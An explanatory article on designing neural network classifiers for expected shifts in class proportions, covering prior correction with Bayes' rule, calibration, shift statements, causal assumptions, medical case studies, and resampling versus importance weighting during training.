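# Designing neural networks to withstand anticipated changes in data, such as shifts in class proportions

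## How a classifier absorbs the class proportions of its training data

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as spam or not spam for an email, or diseased or healthy for a chest X-ray. Many classifiers are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on a large number of numerical weights fitted to labelled examples during training. The data a network is used on seldom matches the data it was trained on, a mismatch researchers call dataset shift or distribution shift. Some shifts are unexpected, but many can be anticipated. A hospital that buys a screening tool usually knows whether its patients are healthier than those in the study behind the tool, and a factory knows that its new camera is noisier than the old one. Designing for an anticipated shift means using that knowledge to choose the training data, the training objective and any later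 correction, so that the network stays accurate after the change.

Changes in class proportions, the share of each class in a body of data, are among the easiest to foresee. Doctors, for example, often know roughly the prevalence of a disease (the share of people who have it) in a place where nobody has yet labelled any images. Because of what a network's output means, a change in these shares can harm its performance even when every individual image looks just as it did in training.

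### What the output means

The network computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function then exponentiates every logit and divides each result by their total, which gives positive numbers that add up to one. *Softmax Regression*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, uses the example of a picture with logits of 1.0 for cat, 2.2 for chicken and 0.3 for dog. Softmax turns these into probabilities of 0.21, 0.69 and 0.10. If the user wants a single answer, the program usually picks the most probable class, here chicken.

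Standard training minimises the average loss over the training examples, in whatever class proportions they occur (statisticians call this empirical risk minimisation). The usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct class. If the network gives a picture a probability of 0.69 of showing a chicken and 0.10 of showing a dog, the loss is about 0.37 when the picture shows a chicken and about 2.30 when it shows a dog. Training adjusts the network's weights a little at a time to reduce the average loss.

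If a certain kind of blurry photograph shows a shirt 60% of the time and a T-shirt 40% of the time, the expected value of this loss is lowest when the network outputs 0.6 and 0.4. So with enough data and a flexible enough network, the output for an image approaches the frequency of each class among similar training images.

The slope of the cross-entropy loss with respect to a class's logit is the predicted probability minus the observed label (1 for the true class, 0 for the others). Networks normally add an adjustable constant to each logit, and at a minimum of the loss the average slope for that constant is zero. The average probability the network gives to a class over the training set therefore equals that class's share of the training set. Stopping early or penalising large weights makes this equality slightly inexact. Still, a network trained on half diseased and half healthy scans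 will put about half its total probability on disease across those scans, even if nobody programs in the proportions.

A network is calibrated if its outputs match the frequencies, so that about 80% of the images given a 0.80 probability of disease show disease. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar, 2020) defines a common measure of calibration, the expected calibration error, by grouping predictions into bins according to their top probability. The error is the average gap between each bin's mean top probability and its share of correct answers, with fuller bins given more weight. Deep networks are often poorly calibrated, usually because they are overconfident. Calibration also depends on the data used to measure it, so a network can be well calibrated on a test set where half the images show disease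 but badly calibrated in a clinic where disease is rare.

Two other measures, per-class recall and precision, concern the network's final answers. Per-class recall is the share of the examples of one class that the network labels correctly. In a medical test, recall on the diseased is the sensitivity and recall on the healthy is the specificity. The plain average of the per-class recalls is the balanced accuracy. Precision, in the same test, is the share of the people labeled diseased who really are. It matters to patients who have had a positive result, and it is much more fragile than recall when class proportions shift.

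### Which part of the data changes

Here x is an input, y is its label and p is a probability distribution. The distribution of labelled examples, p(x, y), can be written as p(y) × p(x given y), which describes drawing a class and then an input from that class. It can also be written as p(x) × p(y given x), which describes drawing an input and then its label. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) sorts shifts by which of these factors changes while the other factor in the same product stays fixed.

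Under label shift, p(y) changes but p(x given y) does not. Alexandari and colleagues use the example of a disease outbreak, in which far more people are ill but the illness produces the same symptoms as before. The probability that a person with those symptoms has the disease, p(y given x), rises during the outbreak. Label shift therefore changes the correct class probabilities for a given input, but only through the class proportions.

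Covariate shift is a change in p(x) while p(y given x) stays the same. An earlier edition of the textbook, *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), illustrates it with a network that is trained on photographs of cats and dogs and then has to classify cartoons. A cartoon cat is still a cat, but the network may classify it poorly.

Finally, the relation between input and label can change, which researchers call concept shift. Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives the example of soft drinks, whose names differ by region in the United States, so the same drink gets different labels in different places.

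The direction of causation can help in choosing between label shift and covariate shift as an assumption. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) starts with the example of diagnosis, where diseases cause symptoms. If the label causes the input, it is reasonable to expect the distribution of inputs within each class to stay the same when the class becomes more common. If the input causes the label, covariate shift is the more natural assumption.

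Real changes in data are not always limited to class proportions. *Evidence synthesis, digital scribes, and translational challenges for artificial intelligence in healthcare* describes a US hospital where COVID changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. Daily sepsis alerts rose by 43% while true cases fell, and the hospital had to withdraw the algorithm. A drop in sepsis cases alone would have led to fewer alerts. If COVID was causing fevers in patients without sepsis, then the inputs within the "no sepsis" class had changed, and correcting for class proportions would not have fixed the tool. The same review mentions a thyroid ultrasound system whose sensitivity dropped from 92% to 84% in different hospitals. Pure label shift cannot explain that drop either, because it does not change sensitivity.

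### Carrying a probability over to new proportions

Suppose that only the class proportions change, from π_old to π_new. Bayes' rule gives the probability of class y for an image x under each set of proportions:

p_old(y given x) = p(x given y) × π_old(y) / p_old(x)

p_new(y given x) = p(x given y) × π_new(y) / p_new(x)

The term p(x given y) is the same in both lines, by the definition of label shift. Dividing the second line by the first removes it:

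p_new(y given x) = p_old(y given x) × [π_new(y) / π_old(y)] × [p_old(x) / p_new(x)]

The last bracket does not depend on the class, so it scales every class equally. The new probability is therefore proportional to the old one times π_new(y) / π_old(y). Dividing each class's product by the sum over all classes makes the probabilities add up to one. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker give this derivation for neural networks in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* and describe the formula as already well known.

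The motivating case is the case-control study, in which researchers recruit equal numbers of patients and healthy people because a random sample would contain too few patients. Suppose a network trained on such data, 50% diseased, outputs 0.80 for disease on an image, but is used in a screening programme where 2% of people have the disease. Correcting for this means multiplying each class's output by the ratio of its new proportion to its training proportion, which gives 0.80 × 0.02/0.50 = 0.032 for the diseased class and 0.20 × 0.98/0.50 = 0.392 for the healthy class. Dividing 0.032 by the sum of the two, 0.424, lowers the probability of disease for the same image from 0.80 to about 0.075.

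Correcting the probability also changes the decision. At 2% prevalence, the corrected probability exceeds 0.5 only when the original output exceeds 0.98. A user who applies the usual cut-off of 0.5 to the original output will flag many people who are probably healthy.

The formula is exact only if the network's output probabilities are exact, and in practice they are not. If the network is overconfident, for example, perhaps only 65% of the training-like images with an output of 0.80 show disease. At 2% prevalence, the true probability of disease for these images is then about 0.037, so the corrected output of 0.075 is about twice what it should be. For this reason, a prior correction is normally combined with a calibration step. In *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023) found that of 53 papers using any of the medical image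 collections in their study, one explicitly mentioned recalibrating the network.

### Accuracy as a weighted average of recalls

We now turn from what a probability means to what happens to accuracy if nobody corrects the network and it keeps giving the same answers to the same images.

Every test example belongs to some class, and a share recall(y) of class y comes out right. Adding up over the classes gives

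accuracy = sum over classes of π(y) × recall(y)

Godau and colleagues use a more general version in which each kind of mistake has its own penalty. With equal penalties, it reduces to one minus accuracy. Label shift changes only the weights π(y). A fixed network's recall for each class stays the same because the distribution of inputs within each class has not changed.

If a diagnostic network has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.80, its accuracy is 0.50 × 0.95 + 0.50 × 0.80 = 87.5% when 50% of the people tested are diseased, and 0.02 × 0.95 + 0.98 × 0.80 = 80.3% when 2% are. Accuracy falls because more of the people tested are healthy, and the network classifies healthy people less accurately than diseased people. Its sensitivity and specificity are the same in both cases.

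Precision falls far more. Out of 1,000 people at 50% prevalence, the test flags 475 of the diseased and 100 of the healthy, so 83% of the flagged people are ill. At 2% prevalence, it flags 19 of the diseased and 196 of the healthy, so precision is 9%. *Artificial Intelligence in Pulmonary Hypertension* warns of this "prevalence trap" for algorithms validated on artificially balanced data, and gives a ratio of ten false positives per true positive at 90% specificity. That ratio holds at 1% prevalence for a test that detects every case, and it rises as prevalence falls further.

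The accuracy formula also shows that a fixed network has the same accuracy on every class mix if and only if its recall is the same for every class. When the data contain only one class, accuracy equals the recall of that class, so accuracy can be the same for every mix only if all the recalls are equal. Conversely, if the recalls are equal, their weighted average is that same number, whatever the weights. When the recalls differ, accuracy is lowest on data made up entirely of the class with the lowest recall, as Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026) point out in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*. For the test above, accuracy can never fall below 80% or rise above 95%.

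Even when a classifier has equal recall on both classes, its precision depends on prevalence. A test with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.88 has 88% accuracy in any population, but its precision is 88% at a prevalence of 50% and about 13% at 2%. Anyone who wants a network to withstand a change in prevalence should therefore specify which metric must stay constant.

### Stable accuracy and best accuracy

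"Robust accuracy" can also mean two things: accuracy that stays the same when the class mix changes, or the best accuracy attainable at each mix. At 2% prevalence, a program that declares everybody healthy is right 98% of the time, against 80.3% for the test above. That program is useless for screening, which suggests that accuracy is a poor goal there. But it shows that the best attainable accuracy is at least 98% at 2% prevalence and approaches 100% as the disease vanishes. Unless the network separates the classes perfectly, the best accuracy must therefore vary with the mix, and a network whose accuracy stays constant must fall short of the best at some mix.

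An experiment by Saerens and colleagues shows both behaviours in one network. They trained a network with 10 hidden units on 500 artificial cases from each of two classes, then tested it on sets of 1,000 cases with different class proportions. They corrected the outputs with the formula above, using the true proportions of each test set, and repeated the whole procedure ten times. The last column here is plain arithmetic, for comparison.

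| Share of the first class in the test set | Accuracy without correction | Accuracy after correction | Always answering the commoner class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90.1% | 94.0% | 90% |
| 30% | 88.6% | 90.0% | 70% |
| 50% | 87.0% | 87.0% | 50% |
| 70% | 89.2% | 90.2% | 70% |
| 90% | 88.5% | 92.0% | 90% |

Without correction, the network's accuracy is nearly constant across the table because its two recalls happen to be close. By the accuracy formula, the column should be a straight line, so the dip in the middle is noise. At either end of the table, however, the uncorrected network does about as well as a program that ignores the input. The correction adds 3.9 points at one end and 3.5 at the other, but nothing in the middle, where there is nothing to correct. It also makes accuracy vary more, over a range of 7 points instead of about 3.

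Godau and colleagues found the same tension in real images. They trained networks for 30 medical classification tasks and compared accuracy on a balanced test set with accuracy on sets where the most common class was up to ten times as frequent as the rarest. The two scores differed by up to 18 percentage points without recalibration and by up to 41 after recalibration to the new proportions. Recalibration can widen the gap because a network tuned to an uneven mix favours the common class, so it becomes more accurate on that mix and less accurate on the balanced one. This is a failure only if the aim is to keep accuracy stable across mixes. On the 24 tasks with two classes, recalibration cut the error rate on the new mix by 25% on average.

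The two aims lead to two broad designs. In the first, the builder fixes the network's decision rule before release. To keep accuracy steady across a range of class mixes, the builder makes the recalls for the different classes similar, either during training or when setting the cut-off. This loses some accuracy on mixes where a network with unequal recalls would do better. Saerens and colleagues mention the classical form of this design, the min-max criterion, which uses the decision rule that would be optimal for the least favourable class proportions. The design does not require knowing the proportions at the place of use, so it suits a device that is sent to many clinics and returns no data to the builder.

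The second design allows the outputs to be corrected, without changing the weights, once the new class proportions are known or have been estimated from unlabelled data. Hu and Barria (2025), in *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors*, prefer this to training a separate network for each set of proportions, which they consider too resource-intensive for many applications.

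Correcting a network for new class proportions works well only if its probability estimates are accurate. Saerens and colleagues also tested the correction on three real medical data sets, training on 50 cases per class and testing on sets with 20% in one class and 80% in the other. Correcting with the true proportions raised accuracy from 67.4% to 78.3% on the diabetes data and from 68.0% to 79.1% on the liver data, but always predicting the more common class would have scored 80% on both. With exact probabilities, the corrected network could not have done worse than that rule, so the shortfall probably comes from poor probability estimates after training on only 100 cases.

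## Writing down which changes to prepare for

A network's design depends on what the builder expects of the data the network will be used on, whether the builder fixes the decision rule before release or plans to correct the outputs later. The first step is to write that expectation down. In a shift statement, the builder sets out what may change, by how much, and what they assume will stay the same. Every method needs such assumptions, though they are easy to leave unwritten. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020) argue in *Causality matters in medical imaging* that if there is no limit on what may differ between training and use, performance in use can be arbitrarily poor and there is little point in learning from the training set.

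### Forms of the statement

The simplest way to describe an expected change is to specify a single target distribution. For example, a builder might take the prevalence of a disease from an epidemiological study and tune the network to exactly that figure. Any error in the figure then carries over into the outputs. In the earlier screening example, an output of 0.80 became 0.075 at a prevalence of 2%. If the true prevalence is 4%, the correct output is 0.143, almost twice as high.

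A builder who is less certain can give a range for each class, such as 1% to 10% for the disease. Ranges suit a product that will go to many hospitals, and the builder can then train for the worst mix they allow. With more than two classes, the ranges constrain each other because the shares must add up to 100%.

Another option is a ball around the training proportions, which means every class mix within some distance of them. One common distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares:

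d(π, π_train) = ½ × sum over classes of |π(y) − π_train(y)|

With two classes, this is the change in the share of either one. A ball centred on 50% disease needs a radius of 0.48 to include 2%, but it then also includes 98%, which will never occur in screening. With ten equally common classes, a radius of only 0.1 lets any class vanish or double. A ball therefore makes most sense when the builder knows roughly how large the change will be but not its direction. Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria (2018), in *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift*, object that methods of this kind guarantee nothing once the change exceeds the size chosen in training. They discuss balls around the whole data distribution, but the objection applies equally to class proportions.

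Some changes, such as a new scanner, have no obvious numerical measure. For these, the builder can list the subgroups or conditions in which the network has to work.

One statement can combine several forms. In the invented example below, a district hospital is about to start using a network that was trained at a cancer centre to recognise melanoma in photographs of moles.

| Part of the data | Cancer centre | District hospital | Entry in the statement |
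|---|---|---|---|
| Share of melanoma | 40% | 10% to 20% in past records | Anywhere from 5% to 25% |
| Stage of the melanomas | Half advanced | Unknown | Assumed the same; compare tumour thickness in pathology reports |
| Which moles doctors photograph | Those they send for biopsy | Those they send for biopsy | Assumed the same; compare referral guidelines |
| Source of the label | Biopsy | Biopsy | Assumed the same; ask both laboratories about borderline cases |
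| Camera | Model A | Models A and B | Must work with each camera |

The builder should also record the performance the network must maintain, for instance a sensitivity of at least 85% with each camera. Castro and colleagues recommend starting by reconstructing how people collected and labelled the data. The table's entries on stage, referral and labels together amount to an assumption of label shift for any one camera, and these entries are the most likely to be wrong.

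### The causal argument for label shift

A more general argument supports Lipton and colleagues' rule of thumb that label shift is a reasonable assumption when diseases cause symptoms. In *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012) describe data as arising when a cause occurs and a mechanism then turns it into an effect. They assume that the mechanism, p(effect given cause), carries no information about how common each cause is. So if one changes, there is no reason to believe that the other has changed too.

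In their handwriting example, a person intends to write a 7, and the intention produces an image of a 7. If sevens become more common, people presumably still write them the same way, so the change is label shift.

When the input causes the label, the same reasoning supports assuming covariate shift instead. If the class proportions change in such a task, a builder can't conclude that label shift has occurred. The inputs or the mechanism may have changed, and Schölkopf and colleagues say one first has to work out which.

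To decide whether the image causes the label or the reverse, Castro and colleagues suggest asking whether the label would have been different if someone had digitally edited the image beforehand. Editing a photograph of a mole can't change a biopsy result, so when the label comes from a biopsy, the disease causes the image. The edit could easily change a doctor's rating of the mole as "benign" or "suspicious", because the doctor rates it by eye. The same photographs can therefore fit label shift when labelled by biopsy and covariate shift when labelled by eye. Labels taken from radiology reports are harder to classify, because the radiologist may have seen blood tests as well as the image. Castro and colleagues accept that such cases may have no single correct answer and ask researchers to state their assumption.

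The independence of cause and mechanism is itself an assumption, and the evidence for it is indirect. Schölkopf and colleagues reasoned that if it holds, unlabelled examples should help a classifier when the label causes the input but not when the input causes the label. They re-analysed published results on 26 data sets for self-training, in which a classifier learns from its own guesses on unlabelled data. Self-training did not significantly reduce errors on the three data sets where the input causes the label, but it helped on several of the others. They sorted the data sets by causal direction using their own judgement, and they call the analysis preliminary. It also doesn't test whether p(x given y) stays the same when prevalence changes, which is the assumption that matters here.

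### What else changes when prevalence changes

The causal argument applies to events that act only on the class, but many real causes of a change in prevalence also affect the images.

The severity of melanoma cases can differ between hospitals. Suppose the network recognises 98% of advanced melanomas and 70% of early ones. At the cancer centre, where half the melanomas are advanced, its sensitivity is 84%. If only a tenth are advanced at the district hospital, its sensitivity falls to about 73%. Correcting for the share of melanoma does not account for this difference, because the correction assumes that the mix of early and advanced cases stays the same. If the training records include the stage, the builder can treat early and advanced melanoma as separate classes. Label shift may then hold for the resulting three classes even though it fails for the original two.

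Referral can also break the label shift assumption. The assumption holds when researchers select patients purely by diagnosis, as in a case-control study, because the images within each class stay representative. But doctors send a mole for biopsy because it looks suspicious, as Castro and colleagues point out. The benign moles in a biopsy collection therefore look more like melanoma than benign moles usually do. A clinic that photographs every mole will have a lower share of melanoma, and its benign images will be easier to classify. If appearance alone decides who gets a biopsy, p(y given x) is the same in both places, so this is covariate shift, and the prior correction would distort probabilities that were already right.

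A change in labelling practice is perhaps the easiest to misread. If pathologists at the new hospital count borderline moles as melanoma, the recorded prevalence rises without any change in the patients, and the melanoma class includes images that the first hospital would have called benign. Castro and colleagues see no clear remedy unless the builder knows how the labelling differs. Without that knowledge, somebody may have to relabel part of the data.

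Changes in routine testing can also affect a model. *The Need to Prioritize Model-Updating Processes in Clinical Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models* gives the example of an algorithm that predicts sepsis from lactate tests. Doctors tend to order the test when they suspect sepsis, so the algorithm learns to treat the order itself as a warning sign. If the hospital decides to test more patients, more people without sepsis will have that warning sign.

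### Several changes at once in a breast-mass study

In *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses*, Moffett, Barnett and colleagues (2025) took three networks trained on mammograms from Duke University and tested them on data from Emory University and from iCAD, a vendor of cancer-detection software. Malignant cases made up 36 of the 78 test images at Duke (46%), 27 of the 103 at Emory (26%) and 447 of the 449 masses in the iCAD set (99.6%). The iCAD share is so high because the researchers could only use masses that somebody had outlined, and iCAD had outlined almost only cancers.

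The sites also differed in many other ways. Emory's patients were younger than Duke's. Most of the Duke images came from GE machines, whereas all of Emory's came from Hologic machines and had passed through proprietary software. One radiologist described the edges of the masses at Duke, but several did so elsewhere, and Emory's radiologists seem to have drawn looser boxes around the masses. Moffett and colleagues also think the tumours themselves probably looked different, though they infer this from the networks' poorer performance, not from direct observation.

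Under label shift, a fixed cut-off should give the same specificity everywhere, which can be checked with their counts. With the same cut-off, VGG-16, a standard image network, correctly classified 35 of 42 benign images at Duke (83%) but only 33 of 76 at Emory (43%). Its sensitivity rose from 29 of 36 (81%) to 26 of 27 (96%). Specificity also fell sharply for the other two networks. The samples are small and include several images from some patients, but a 40-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

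VGG-16 evidently gave higher scores to Emory's images in both classes, possibly because of the different image processing or the looser boxes. The evidence that it became worse at ranking malignant masses above benign ones is weaker, because the confidence intervals for the two hospitals overlap. A builder who had prepared only for a fall in malignancy from 46% to 26% would have anticipated the correct proportions but wrongly assumed that scores within each class would stay the same.

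### Which changes dominate in tabular data

Two hospitals are too few to show how common such failures are. *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) makes a broader comparison for data in tables, such as census records. Its testbed, WhyShift, contains five data sets on economic and traffic questions, with models trained on one state, city or year and tested on another.

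To find the source of each loss in accuracy, they used a method from *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023). It reweights the data from both places so that the inputs match, and compares the model's errors on them. Any remaining gap must come from a change in p(y given x), and the method attributes the rest of the loss to the change in inputs. Among 169 moves that cost more than 8 percentage points of accuracy, 87% owed over half of the loss to a change in p(y given x). (The paper's introduction puts the share at 80%.)

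This is a good reason not to assume covariate shift in tabular data, but it does not show that label shift is rare. Label shift also changes p(y given x), and the figure does not separate it from other changes in that relation.

Liu and colleagues suspect that missing variables are often the cause. When they applied a California income classifier to Puerto Rico, accuracy fell by about 10 points, but adding a variable for English proficiency reduced the drop to about 2 points. The same variable made no significant difference when they applied the classifier to South Dakota. *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* describes a similar mechanism in medicine, where an unmeasured factor can influence both the predictors and the outcome. Liu and colleagues expect less of this problem in images and text, which usually contain most of the information that determines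 the label, but they did not test either.

They also compared 22 learning algorithms and found that the ranking depended heavily on the kind of change. Methods designed for imbalanced classes or groups did about as well as the ordinary decision-tree model they were built on. For the move to Puerto Rico, identifying the people the model was getting wrong and collecting 250 labelled examples of them helped more than adding 250 examples at random. These results support working out what the change is before choosing a method.

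### Declaring the unstable parts in advance

Some builders know which process will differ between sites but not what it will look like at the next one. Subbaswamy and Saria (2018), in *Counterfactual Normalization*, call a method reactive if it uses unlabelled data from the new site, and proactive if the builder must prepare without any. In their later work with Schulam, the builder draws a causal diagram, with arrows from causes to effects, and marks the mechanisms that may change. An algorithm then looks for a predictor that does not depend on the marked mechanisms.

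Their example is a tool that diagnoses lung cancer from chest pain and aspirin use. Cancer causes chest pain, and aspirin relieves it. Smokers are more likely to have cancer, and also more likely to take aspirin because of their risk of heart disease, but the data do not record who smokes. An ordinary classifier therefore treats aspirin as a hint of smoking, and the value of the hint depends on how doctors at the training hospital prescribe. Bayes' rule shows where this enters:

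p(cancer given pain, aspirin) ∝ p(cancer) × p(aspirin given cancer) × p(pain given cancer, aspirin)

Only the middle factor depends on prescribing habits. Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria drop it, keep the other two and rescale the result. Deleting aspirin from the inputs would not work, because the meaning of a patient's pain depends on whether they have taken aspirin. If the builder also marks the prevalence of cancer as changeable, the method drops p(cancer) too, which amounts to treating the classes as equally common.

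Discarding information can make predictions less accurate if the change turns out to be mild. Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria (2019), in *A Universal Hierarchy of Shift-Stable Distributions*, predicted bicycle rentals from the weather, training on one season and testing on the other three. A model using only humidity and wind speed, which had a stable relation to rentals, had an average squared error of 58, compared with 51 for a model using all the inputs. But its errors varied much less from test to test, with a range of 35 instead of 105. The stable model is the better choice when avoiding a rare, very bad result matters more than the average. The comparison is slightly biased in its favor because the researchers used data from all four seasons to help choose the stable inputs.

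The larger difficulty is that the guarantee holds only if the diagram is right. Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria describe a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and learned that patients with asthma were at lower risk. The hospital had been sending those patients straight to intensive care, which kept more of them alive. Using the model to decide whom to admit would have been dangerous. A builder who left the admission policy out of the diagram would have had no reason to distrust the link with asthma, and the method would have kept it.

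In their test on the bicycle data, Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria had to propose a diagram because they did not know the true one. Their method had the lowest error in three of eight cases. Anchor regression, which assumes that changes have a limited size, had the lowest or joint lowest error in the other five. When the diagram is uncertain, Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria suggest learning which diagrams are compatible with the data and checking how much the solution varies among them.

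## Choosing the proportions of the training examples

A training set can have different class proportions from the archive it came from. Suppose 1% of the photographs in an archive of moles show melanoma, and the builder wants similar recall on both classes, or a network tuned to a clinic where the share is 15%. The builder can collect more melanoma photographs, repeat existing ones, generate artificial ones or drop some of the benign moles. The builder can also keep the examples as they are and give some of them more weight in the loss.

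### What each method costs

Of these methods, only collecting more examples adds real information about the rare class, but it is usually the most expensive. At a prevalence of 2%, finding 1,000 more patients through random testing means testing about 50,000 people. Picking known patients from records is much cheaper, but a specialist centre's records may contain too many advanced cases.

Oversampling, which means repeating rare examples, needs no new labels. *Deep Transfer Learning for Classification of Variable Sources* (2021), which classifies astronomical objects whose brightness varies, had 29,516 examples of one kind of red giant and 165 quasars. To balance these two classes, each quasar must appear about 179 times in every pass through the data (an epoch), which makes the epoch about twice as long. After six epochs the network has seen each quasar more than a thousand times, so it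 may overfit, memorising those 165 instead of learning what quasars have in common. *Extending Machine Learning to Predict Unbalanced Physics Course Outcomes* (2020) warns of the same problem with duplicated student records.

Undersampling, or dropping examples from the common class, makes training faster but throws data away. Balancing the red giants and quasars this way would leave 330 of 29,681 examples. Discarding data matters less when the common class is so large that a small part of it still covers its variety. Drawing a fresh subset of the common class for each epoch wastes less data.

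The best-known method for creating artificial examples is SMOTE, which places a new point between an example from a rare class and one of its near neighbours in that class. This makes sense for a table of measurements, where a point halfway between two patients may describe a plausible third. It makes less sense for photographs, because blending two of them produces a double exposure. The artificial examples also have to follow the real distribution within the class, which is hard to check with few real examples.

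The last method, importance weighting, multiplies each example's loss by

w(y) = π_target(y) / π_train(y)

For a network trained on 40% melanoma and intended for 15%, the weight is 0.375 for melanomas and about 1.42 for benign moles. If L_y is the expected loss on class y, the weighted loss averages to

sum over classes of π_train(y) × w(y) × L_y = sum over classes of π_target(y) × L_y

which is the ordinary loss at the target proportions. Weights proportional to 1/π_train(y) treat all classes as equally common and so aim at balanced accuracy.

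*A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (Kimura and Hino, 2024) notes that importance weights give an unbiased estimate of the target loss but are numerically unstable in small samples. A common remedy is to raise the weights to a power between 0 and 1, which improves stability but trains the network for a different class mix from the target. For example, if a rare class makes up 1% of the training examples and 50% of the target data, the raw weights are 50 for the rare class and about 0.5 for the rest. Taking square roots reduces the rare-class weight to about 7.1 and raises the other to about 0.7, so the rare class makes up only 9% of the total weight.

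### Repeating compared with weighting

*Upsample or Upweight?* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2024) proves that doubling an example's loss is equivalent to including the example twice, provided each training step uses the whole data set. The two methods differ when networks learn from small random batches, as they normally do.

Suppose again that 1% of the examples are rare and the builder wants them to count for half. With weighting and batches of 64, about 53% of batches contain no rare example at all. When one does turn up, its loss counts 99 times as much as a common example's, so the updates jump about. With resampling, roughly half of every batch is rare. If all examples have gradients of similar size, the mean squared size of a single-example update under weighting, relative to resampling, is

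sum over classes of π_target(y)² / π_train(y) = 0.5²/0.99 + 0.5²/0.01 ≈ 25

Li and colleagues tested this on machine translation from English into Czech, with 56 million training examples, and into Romanian, with 600,000. Resampling cut the variance of the gradient's size between batches from 2.25 to 0.62. It also reached a low validation loss sooner than weighting at every setting they tried, although weighting eventually reached it too. *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients* (An, Ying and Zhu, 2020) reports the same advantage in regression and classification, and *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model* (2021) gives a similar variance argument for class imbalance.

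A network that learns rare examples faster also overfits them sooner. When Li and colleagues trained a network on French and Romanian and repeated the Romanian examples heavily, it began to overfit Romanian before it had finished learning French. Their remedy, Cooldown, repeats the rare languages heavily in the first half of training and returns to the natural proportions in the second. In a test with eight languages, it raised translation quality for the rarest by 3.1 BLEU points (a measure of overlap with reference translations) and lowered it for the common languages by 0.2, compared with using natural proportions throughout. The argument about noisy batches should also apply to classifiers, but the size of the gain may not carry over, because languages aren't classes.

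### Training on many class mixes

With an ordinary loss, varying the share of melanoma from batch to batch does very little to prepare a network for the whole range its builder expects, say 5% to 25%, as two lines of algebra can show.

Write θ for the network's weights and L_y(θ) for its expected loss on class y. Under label shift the examples within each class stay the same, so L_y(θ) does not depend on the mix, and the expected loss at class proportions π is

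L(θ, π) = sum over classes of π(y) × L_y(θ)

If the builder draws π at random for each batch, the average over all the draws is

E[L(θ, π)] = sum over classes of E[π(y)] × L_y(θ) = L(θ, mean of π)

The loss is linear in the class proportions π, so averaging it over a range of proportions gives the same objective as training at their mean. For example, drawing the share of melanoma for each batch uniformly between 5% and 25% gives the same objective, and therefore the same best network, as fixing it at 15%. Varying the share only adds noise, raising the standard deviation of the actual share of melanoma in batches of 64 from 4.5 to about 7 percentage points.

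Anyone who tries random mixes should therefore compare them with training at their mean proportion. A network trained on random mixes may well look better at the clinic than one trained at the original 40%, but moving the mean to 15% would be enough to explain the improvement.

The conclusion changes if the objective is the worst loss over the range instead of the average, because a maximum is not linear in π. Worst-case training, covered in a later section, relies on this. The conclusion also changes if the network receives the class proportions as an extra input, because its outputs, and therefore L_y, can then vary with the proportions. Under label shift, however, the builder can instead use Bayes' rule to adjust the outputs of a single ordinary network.

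Batch normalisation is a practical exception. This common component rescales a network's internal values using their mean and variance over the current batch, so during training the output for one image depends on the other images in the batch. A batch with many melanomas shifts the output for every image in it, so L_y depends on the mix and the algebra no longer holds exactly. In use, the network normally relies on fixed averages stored during training, so the other images no longer affect the output. It is hard to predict whether varied batches help or harm such a network, so keeping every batch close to the mean mix is safer.

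The order of training also matters, because a network trained for a long time on one mix and then for a long time on another will end up fitted more closely to the second. If the mixes come from different hospitals, the images will differ as well as the proportions, which can be useful for reasons unrelated to the class mix.

### The fading effect of importance weights

The argument so far has assumed that the weights in the loss affect the final trained network. *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (Byrd and Lipton, 2019) found that they often don't.

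Their main experiment used photographs of cats and dogs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images, with 5,000 training images per class. They trained a convolutional network for 1,000 epochs with weights ranging from 256:1 in favour of one class to 256:1 in favour of the other, and repeated each setting from nine random starting points. They then measured the share of test images that each network labelled as dogs. The weights had a large effect on this share early in training. By the end, the share showed no clear relation to the weights, and test accuracy was between 80% and 85% for all weightings.

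The networks tended to agree even on individual images. On an average test image, 82% of the 17 differently weighted models gave the same label, compared with 78% agreement between networks that differed only in their random starting point. This comparison slightly favors the differently weighted models, because each was a majority vote over nine networks.

Byrd and Lipton saw the same fading when they trained BERT, a language model pretrained on a large body of text, to recognise paraphrases. With extreme weights, the share of pairs that the model labelled as paraphrases took over 100 epochs to settle, whereas people usually train BERT on a new task for three or four. Such short training would explain why importance weights often seem to work. Lipton, Wang and Smola had earlier used them to correct for label shift in networks trained for only 10 epochs.

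Several of their variations bear on design:

- An L2 penalty, which discourages large values of the network's own weights, restored part of the effect. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not.
- A residual network, a deeper design with shortcut connections, still responded to importance weights after 1,000 epochs, but only with batch normalisation.
- Flipping 5% of the training labels made no meaningful difference, because the network could memorise the wrong labels too.
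- Removing images of one class moved predictions towards the other, and weighting the loss to compensate did not restore the balance.

Later evidence is less consistent. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), a small replication, also found that the effect faded, but an L2 penalty did not restore it when the classes were imbalanced. In *Comparing Importance Sampling Based Methods for Mitigating the Effect of Class Imbalance* (2024), multiplying the loss for rare classes in satellite images by 1.5 to 10 had no consistent effect. However, each image has several labels, so a larger weight on an image of slash-and-burn clearing also gave more weight to the common label "primary" (primary forest), which may have made the method less effective.

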